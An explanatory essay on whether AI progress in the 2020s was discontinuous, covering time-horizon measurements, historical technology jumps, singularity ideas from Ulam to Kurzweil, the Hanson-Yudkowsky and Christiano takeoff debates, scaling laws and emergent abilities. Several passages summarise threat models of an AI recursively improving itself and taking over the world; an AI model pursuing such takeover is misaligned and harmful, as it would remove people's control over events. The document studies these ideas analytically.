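# Whether AI capabilities jumped in the 2020s, and the idea of a quiet singularity

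## What would count as a discontinuity

In 2020, the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems could write a few shaky paragraphs. By 2026, they were completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and proving famous open conjectures in mathematics. Some researchers and commentators see this as a break with the past, while others see a steady trend that most people noticed late. A few say that a *singularity* has begun, meaning a point past which machines smarter than people drive technological change that people can no longer predict or control. Some of them call it a quiet singularity, one that most people would barely notice.

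The question is whether AI suddenly got better, started getting better faster, or did neither. Two measurements from November 2026 show why the answer is not obvious. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours on a set of tasks with checkable answers. The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on work that the company's own researchers hand to AI agents, which are models that carry out a job in many steps. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded unaided an estimated 46% of the time. The task length at which models succeed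 half the time was therefore more than three working days on the test tasks, but roughly three hours on the work at OpenAI.

### Models and their measurement

A *language model* is a program that predicts text. Its developers have it guess each next fragment of an enormous quantity of writing, and adjust its internal numbers so that later guesses are slightly better. Further training enables it to answer questions, write code or work as an agent. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in all of this training. It is an input, so its growth should be distinguished from the gain in ability that each doubling produces. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

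Researchers mostly measure ability with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that models score near the maximum. Someone then writes a harder test, but nobody can compare scores on the new test with scores on the old one. High scores can also overstate ability. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

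METR designed its *time horizon* to avoid saturation by putting very easy and very hard tasks on one scale. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script). One in the middle takes 56 minutes (writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples), and some take eight hours or more. The researchers timed skilled people on most of these tasks and then tested 13 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on them. For each model, they fitted a curve of the chance of success against the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, it was around 50 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability are about a fifth as long.

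A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the right comparison is a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing of the project beforehand, working on a self-contained task with a clear criterion of success. Most office work is messier than that, which probably accounts for some of the gap between 27 hours and three.

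### Jumps, changes of slope and divergences

A *discontinuity* is a break with an earlier trend, either a jump or a change of slope. A *jump* is a sudden rise in level above what the earlier trend predicted. A *change of slope* is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, with or without a jump at the start. A *divergence* is a widening gap between two measures that one might expect to move together. It can happen without a discontinuity in either measure if the two change at different steady rates.

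Suppose an index of AI ability has been rising 8 points a year and now stands at 100. The trend predicts 108 a year from now, but the best model then scores 112. The extra 4 points equal half a year's progress at the old rate, so this is a jump of half a year. If the best scores in the next two years are 120 and 128, progress has returned to 8 points a year, and the lead over the original trend stays at half a year for as long as that rate holds.

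Now suppose that there is no jump but that the index starts rising 15 points a year. After one year it stands at 115, which is 7 points above trend and looks just like a jump of nearly a year. After two years it stands at 130 against a predicted 116, a lead of a year and three quarters. After three it is at 145 against 124, and the lead exceeds two and a half years. The lead keeps growing, and that is the sign of a change of slope. A single new model cannot reveal which of the two has happened. (The arithmetic also assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the index, which Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies of every existing measure of AI ability.)

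### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts applied the same unit, years of progress at the previous rate, to older technologies. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, the researchers picked a metric, collected its record values, and extended the past trend forward from the last record. They then converted any new record into years of progress at the old rate and subtracted the years that had really gone by. In their own example a metric grows 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units amount to 100 years of progress delivered in five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. (Their word "discontinuity" covers jumps only.)

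Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps on the list, raising the energy released by a given weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of the trend set by ships. That result depends heavily on the choice of metric, because the cable took some 16 hours to carry 98 words, and a long enough message would still have arrived sooner by sea.

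The record temperature for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, jumped and began rising faster at about the same time. In 1987 a new ceramic compound raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts by 140 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been climbing by 0.41 degrees a year, and around the time of that discovery the rate rose to 5.7. Land speed records changed rate without a large jump. When jet-propelled cars arrived, the rate rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the long-run trend. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed rate sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

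It is debatable how much these findings apply to AI. About a third of the trends contained a large jump that the researchers judged to be a clear departure from the past, but they had sought out trends likely to contain one, so the share is at best an upper bound. They examined two AI series, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rates in an image-recognition contest that the program AlexNet won in 2012. Neither had a jump of more than ten years, although the contest had only two years of earlier data. Ten years is also a coarse threshold for the present argument. On the index above, a single model would have to score 80 points above trend to reach it. The threshold would exclude a model that arrived two years early, even though such a model would be an enormous surprise to people in the field.

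### Three curves, one of which reaches infinity

The size of a jump also depends on which curve is used to extend the past trend. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship. AI Impacts calculates that it came around 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the sizes of Royal Navy ships also fit a hyperbola, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

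Three curves matter here. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, includes all of them among the candidates it fits to recent scores:

- linear: y = a + bt
- exponential: y = a + b·e^(ct)
- hyperbolic: y = a + b/(t0 − t)

Here y is the level, t is time, t0 is a fixed date, and a, b and c are constants, with b and c positive. A line adds the same amount every year. An exponential (taking a as zero) multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time is constant. It eventually passes any given level, but its value is finite at every date. The hyperbola grows without limit as t approaches t0, because its denominator, t0 − t, approaches zero. It has no value at the date t0, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

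If a is again zero, a hyperbola doubles whenever the time left until t0 halves. With eight years left, the first doubling takes four years, the next takes two, then one, then six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into the eight years. The table shows three curves that all start at 10 and reach 20 in year 4.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
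| 2 | 15 | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 25 | 28.3 | 40 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 33.6 | 80 |
| 7.5 | 28.8 | 36.7 | 160 |
| 8 | 30 | 40 | no value |

For the first four years the curves stay within two points of one another. With slightly noisy data from that period, it would be hard to tell which curve the data came from, yet the forecasts for year 8 range from 30 to infinity. METR compared the fits for AI models released from early 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fit much better than the line or the hyperbola. Epoch AI has since found a change of slope around the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

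A hyperbola has no jump or kink before t0, and each point can be predicted exactly from the earlier ones. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* draws a related distinction between discontinuous progress and progress that is fast but continuous, and notes that world economic output over the last 10,000 years roughly follows a hyperbola. So a singularity in the mathematical sense could approach without any discontinuity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop working by t0. The hyperbola for naval ships put t0 in the late 1860s, but nothing remarkable happened then, and shipbuilders took about forty years to outdo the *Great Eastern* on many measures.

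### Doubling times as yearly multiples

Most claims about the speed of AI progress come as doubling times, which are hard to compare by eye. If something doubles every d months, it doubles 12/d times in a year and so grows by a factor of 2^(12/d). Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time of the horizon at about seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the same figure and adds that the pace may have quickened to four months in 2024. With the 3.6 months of Kinniment and colleagues, that makes:

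| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3.3 times | about 11 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 hours |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 100 hours |

Steady doubling is a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis goes up by multiples (1, 10, 100), and the definitions above still apply. A drop in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is a change of slope. If a model has twice the horizon that a seven-month doubling trend predicts, that is a jump of seven months.

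These estimates are less exact than the decimals suggest. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend since 2023, mostly on the same models, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. That raised the yearly growth factor from 4.6 to about 7, and much of that increase came from the choice of tasks. Errors in the human timings affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

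### Ability, use and the economy

Everything so far concerns what models can do. Their use and their economic effects are separate series, and any one of the three can show a discontinuity while the others continue on their earlier trends.

Some older technologies jumped on one measure but not on another, or not at the same time. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 failed after about a month, and reliable service began only with another cable in 1866, eight years after the jump in ability. Nuclear weapons represented 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but they were not clearly a cheaper way of producing an explosion. Penicillin was a famous advance in treating syphilis, yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from the disease.

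Some writers expect the same kind of lag with AI. *Is AI progress slowing down?* argues that the size of AI's social and economic effects has very little to do with its ability, because companies still have to build products and people have to take them up. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work lags far behind the benchmark horizons and that the gap grows every month. The gap could be growing even if ability has jumped, and its growth does not imply that use has stalled. OpenAI's estimate for those two-to-four-hour research tasks was 23% in March 2026, half of what it was in October.

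## Before 2020: the singularity idea and the argument about takeoff speed

The dispute over whether AI would improve suddenly is much older than language models. Writers had discussed a technological singularity since the 1950s, though they did not all mean the same event by it. By 2018, their arguments were precise enough for later developments to settle parts of the dispute.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

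After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote an obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. He reported the conversation in a single sentence, in his own words, and did not mention thinking machines, a date, or any way to tell that the point had arrived. Just before that sentence, he quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, so the change they discussed may not have been a triumph of technology.

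Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the part of the singularity idea about machines to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and would at some stage take control. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, first in 1959 and then in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that someone would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to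 control it.

The definition gives a test, though a severe one. A machine that outdoes every mathematician but can't run a company fails it. The conclusion also needs more than Good's premises provide, because each machine can improve on the last without any explosion. If every redesign gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first. What matters is how the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. With y for the level and k for a positive constant, three simple possibilities are:

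- dy/dt = k, where improvement gets no help from earlier improvement and y follows a straight line
- dy/dt = ky, where y grows exponentially
- dy/dt = ky², where y follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite at a finite date

Good gave a reason to expect some feedback, but no reason to expect hyperbolic growth rather than exponential or slower growth. Of the machine-learning researchers who answered a survey question about the intelligence explosion argument in 2017, 29% thought it likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds and half thought it unlikely.

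In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used Ulam's word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion Good had described. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biology. He regarded it as essential to the singularity, and without it he expected a glut of new technology that people would never properly absorb.

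Vinge called the event a "singularity" because it would be a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Unpredictability alone is a weak criterion, since nobody can forecast next year's share prices either, but Vinge also gave signs to look for. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work until true technological unemployment arrived. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster, and he thought the time this took had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months. The trigger would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might believe they were only tweaking some parameters. The human era would end a month or two after the trigger, or perhaps a day or two after it.

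He also described how the singularity could fail to happen. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever wake up. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had estimated that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute so much that machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

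Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, chose later dates and expected a smoother path. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge exchanging typed messages with it could not tell it from a person. He set the singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be about a billion times greater than all the human intelligence of his own day. He reaffirmed both dates in 2024. He reasoned from the price of computing, calculating that by around 2020, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain. A single technology, such as the vacuum tube, follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. Kurzweil expected a new technology to take over as each one levelled off, so that the overall trend would remain exponential or faster.

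Kurzweil also wrote of a "knee" where exponential growth turns almost vertical. An exponential curve has no knee, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart. The year 2045 is therefore when his curve passes a level he considered profound enough to count as the singularity, and the curve itself doesn't change there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued in 2007 that Kurzweil's version conflicts with the others. Good expected a sudden upswing and Vinge expected forecasting to break down, while Kurzweil extended present trends past the arrival of superhuman machines to make forecasts.

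### A singularity in the past

In an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine, the science fiction writer Terry Bisson declared that the singularity had already happened and "We missed it". His evidence was the life of his mother, who was born in a small Kentucky town thirty miles from the nearest city, an overnight trip by steamboat. She lived to hear Caruso on a record, to own a telephone, radio and television, and to fly to her son's wedding in New York in three hours. Bisson's curve of technological progress began with printing 500 years ago, shot up around 1900 and has since levelled off. He considered the iPod only a refinement of the gramophone. He also claimed that computers would never tell people anything that people had not told them. The famous conjectures that AI systems proved in 2026 are strong evidence against that claim, because no person had proved them.

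The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) made a similar case as a checklist in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. He identified the singularity with the industrial revolution and thought it was over by the end of 1918. In his account, the long nineteenth century had exponential technological growth that even geniuses could not forecast, a disorienting change in how people lived and thought, and a fusion of people with machines. It also produced markets and bureaucracies, which he counted as vast, inhuman, ever-expanding systems for processing information. The economic historian Brad DeLong has taken up the argument with different dates. He thinks the years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities and those from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns in which people are likely to live.

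Alan Jacobs objected to Shalizi in The New Atlantis, arguing that a singularity people can fail to notice, or whose occurrence is open to debate, cannot be the one its believers hope for. "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all," he wrote, using the theological term for the end of history.

This is too strong as a general rule. People living through the industrial revolution noticed the railways and the factories, but the name became common in English only in the 1880s. People can notice the parts of a transition and still disagree about what it amounts to, so their disagreement does not show that nothing happened. Superhuman machines could arrive in this way too, since Good's definition covers every intellectual activity and people could argue for years about whether a given system met it. Jacobs's argument works better for the event that Vinge described, because if a runaway ends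 the human era within a month or two, few people will be left to debate whether it occurred.

A reader of Jacobs's piece made a better objection to Shalizi by quoting Vinge's remark that superhumanity is the essence of the singularity. Shalizi conceded that his markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way people experience intelligence. By Vinge's definition, then, the industrial era brought the glut of riches without the singularity. The objection does not apply to later claims of an undramatic singularity that do involve superhuman machines, such as the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in "The Gentle Singularity" in 2025.

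Vinge had little patience with the idea of a gradual singularity. In *Peri-Singular*, the writer and virtual-reality expert Mark Pesce recalls having dinner with him about six years after the 1993 essay. When Pesce suggested that there would be a fairly long run-up, Vinge roared back that Pesce was a "gradualist". Pesce accepts the label. He points out that the extinction at the end of the Permian period, which killed 85% of species, looks almost instantaneous in the rocks but took at least tens of thousands of years. He thinks the singularity could look just as abrupt to later historians and still take a long time for the people living through it.

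### Yudkowsky against Hanson

The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about its speed on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

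In Yudkowsky's scenario, which Haggstrom (2013) summarises, an AI becomes better than people at building AI and creates a smarter one, which does the same. Perhaps within weeks or even hours, the resulting AI is smart enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky expected this increase to be local as well as fast, happening inside one project while the rest of the world carried on much as before.

Hanson replied that tools have always helped to improve other tools. Sometimes a set of them improves together very quickly, but such bursts usually run out, and he counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve its own tools in private until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

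The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also thought that information now leaks between competitors more easily than in the distant past, making it harder for one to get far ahead.

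Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software helped the team work, but it did not give them better brains for designing the next version. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking improves the thing that makes the improvements. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, where the return grows with the sum already accumulated. He thought a process with several such loops should either peter out or explode, and that anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

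Engelbart is a single case, and his tools always needed people to use them, so his failure is weak evidence about machines that can do the research themselves. But the middle ground between stalling and exploding is wider than Yudkowsky's argument implies. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of the current level, dy/dt = k√y, the level grows roughly with the square of time. It keeps rising without exploding, as it does for any power of y between zero and one, though with a large enough k the growth could still look very fast to the people watching. The argument therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish and how much research an AI can do per day, and in 2008 nobody had measured either.

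### Why "slow takeoff" is fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, gives the categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Yudkowsky's "weeks" fall between fast and moderate. A bigger problem is that a takeoff's length is hard to check because, as Kokotajlo notes, the criteria for saying one has happened are generally ambiguous.

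In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff in this sense. He argued that it's usually easier to build a worse version of something first, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal. So he expected AI capable of pushing growth to around 50% a year to arrive some years before AI capable of pushing it to 100%. He acknowledged nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to the pattern of worse versions coming first. He thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between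 chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains even though only humans have built an industrial civilisation. If AI works the same way, a nearly human-level system would be almost useless and the next one would transform everything. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in science or industry, whereas developers work directly on making AI useful.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that what evolution had selected for was irrelevant. A modest change to an apelike brain had opened up a huge range of new abilities at once, so modest changes of that kind must exist. He also denied that a nearly finished invention has nearly the full effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes, for example, were not aeroplanes that flew 80% more slowly. He added that rules and habits would keep half-capable AI out of much of the economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead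 of a day achieves little if approval takes most of the remaining time.

The general record of technology favours Christiano. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) than for technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare, though it left the question open. But that record mostly concerns what machines can do. It is weaker evidence about whether partial ability turns into economic output, which is where Yudkowsky's vaccine example applies.

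"Slow" is a strange word for what Christiano had in mind, as a few growth rates show.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 14 years | 5% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output has grown by around 3% a year in recent decades, and by about 5% in the boom after the Second World War, the fastest sustained growth on record. A slow takeoff would begin with output doubling in four years, which is more than three times the postwar rate. Hyperbolic growth also counts as slow, because output doubles over four years before it doubles over one, even though it could be heading for a mathematical singularity in less than a decade. A sudden jump would not count as slow, for example if an economy grew by 3% a year and then doubled in the next twelve months.

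*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends calling takeoffs smooth or sharp instead of slow or fast, because readers tend to think "slow" means more time. But if weaker systems are already transforming the economy, large effects may come sooner.

Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He looked for any doubling of output with no earlier doubling at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, when farming began, and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The records for the older case are especially sparse. He found no later cases, so even the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this ratio, and a fast takeoff would be the first in 5,000 years.

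Economic output may still be the wrong thing to watch. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people could lose the ability to steer events before growth accelerates at all. In that case, the test result would come too late to be useful.

### What the 2020s could settle

Some of these predictions have deadlines. Vinge's window closes in 2030, and Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is 2029. Others concern how takeoff would happen. In *Emulations Go Foom*, a November 2008 post, Hanson wrote that takeoff would most likely begin with emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning overtook that technology. Hanson's wider claim, that progress comes from many small insights spread over many teams, does not depend on emulations. It implies that rivals should stay close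 behind the leading developer, whereas Yudkowsky's local takeoff requires one project to pull far ahead at some point. The time competitors need to match the best model is therefore useful evidence, although a small gap today can't rule out a large one later.

The existence of weaker forerunners does much less to distinguish the two sides. Yudkowsky granted that people could look back after a fast takeoff and find earlier systems that pointed towards it. He and Christiano disagreed about how much those systems would do. Christiano expected them to have radically transformed the world before the most powerful AI arrived, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing by perhaps 5% a year until the world ended abruptly.

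Yudkowsky would be wrong if world output doubled over four years, and Christiano would be wrong if it doubled in one year without first doubling over four. Ordinary growth, which Bisson's flattened curve implies, refutes neither of them. It would be evidence against Christiano only if it continued while AI came close to outdoing people at most kinds of work.

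## 2020 to 2023: scaling, GPT-3 and GPT-4

The arguments of 2008 and 2018 relied on analogies with apes, aeroplanes and past economies, but in January 2020 a team at OpenAI published measurements. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They scored each model by its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The model's score is the average of these losses, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

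### Loss as a power law

The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were plentiful:

- parameters, N: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- tokens of training text, D: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- training compute, C: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The unit of compute here is the petaflop/s-day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. With one petaflop/s-day, the third formula gives a loss of 2.66, so the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 7% (e^−2.66). With a thousand, the loss is 1.88 and the probability is about 15%. The exponent is so small that halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

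These formulas contain no threshold. Loss can fall suddenly only if someone suddenly spends far more on training or finds a better method. If compute doubles every ten months, loss falls by a steady 4% or so a year. This favours Christiano's expectation of smooth progress, but Kaplan and colleagues pointed out a gap in the argument themselves. Smooth improvement in loss, they warned, might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". (The steady decline in loss did not last either: by METR's calculation, OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026.)

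Their advice on how to spend compute turned out to be wrong. They had recommended using a tenfold increase to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this recommendation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The earlier team had used the same training schedule for every run, however much text it covered, and this had distorted the comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with three terms:

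L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what people write. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training.

DeepMind tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so the two used about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. Better methods can therefore produce jumps in capability even when loss falls smoothly with compute.

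### Was GPT-3 a jump?

Given the scaling laws, part of the question becomes one about compute, which is easier to track than ability. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21.3 months |
| 2010 to 2022 | Ordinary | 5.7 months |
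| Late 2015 to 2022 | Unusually large | 9.9 months |

Training compute began growing faster, without a jump, around 2010, when researchers turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In late 2015, large companies began training systems such as the Go program AlphaGo with about a hundred times the usual compute, equal to more than three years of growth at the ordinary rate. But the study identified these large systems by intuition, and among record-setting systems alone, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015. Both doubling times since 2010 are much longer than the earlier estimate of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, which came from only 15 systems.

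OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive system of 2017. Even at a ten-month doubling time, the record for training compute should have grown roughly tenfold between the two systems, so GPT-3 was below trend for AI as a whole.

GPT-3 stood out more among language models. With 175 billion parameters, it was ten times the size of any earlier one, not counting "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that language models were by then doubling in size every four to eight months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes between one and a little over two years. Epoch AI's *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* dates the start of that faster growth to around 2018, about two years before GPT-3.

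GPT-3 did its tasks in a way that people found new. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could often manage with a description and 10 to 100 examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, a record for systems that could not look anything up. It still struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The team also tested seven smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, and found that performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size.

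People already disagreed in 2021 about whether this amounted to a jump. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online debate, one participant plotted the best results on Penn Treebank, a standard text for testing prediction, and judged GPT-3 to be a discontinuity of one or two years and therefore not very shocking. The pseudonymous writer Gwern called such analysis "a precise answer to the wrong question". A model that scored 0.80 on this measure was useful and one that scored 0.90 was largely useless, but no one could tell why from the scores. No one who extrapolated the line had said in advance which abilities would appear at which point on it.

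Others replied that anyone who expects an ability to jump should name one that can be measured and bet on it. One of them found it suspicious that the discontinuous part was always the part that was hard to measure, and cited a study of a Google chatbot in which people's ratings of its replies improved linearly with its predictive score. Gwern's objection still holds, because a linear trend in one ability is little evidence about another. But his objection doesn't include an estimate of the jump's size. Researchers would have needed a record of how earlier models did on the same tasks without special training to measure the jump in years of progress, and that record was very short.

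### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which ability seemed to jump. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a chart, the score stays close to random guessing until training compute passes some threshold, then climbs well above it.

| Ability | Model | Compute at which it appeared (operations) |
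|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Answering the MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Judging what a word means in context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

GPT-3 failed the last of these tests, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with far more compute and no major change of design.

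An ability that rises abruptly with compute can still develop gradually over time. At a ten-month doubling time, compute takes almost three years to grow tenfold, and the models that Wei and colleagues compared often differed several-fold in compute. An ability could therefore emerge over a year or more and still appear as a sudden jump on their charts.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the cliffs come mostly from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that a correct answer is n tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability p. If errors are independent, which is only roughly true, the chance of a completely correct answer is p^n. For an answer of ten tokens:

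| p | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match, p^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The model gets one fewer token wrong with each of the first four steps, but its exact-match score barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A small test makes the effect stronger, because on a hundred questions a model in either of the first two rows would more likely than not score zero, as if it lacked the ability completely.

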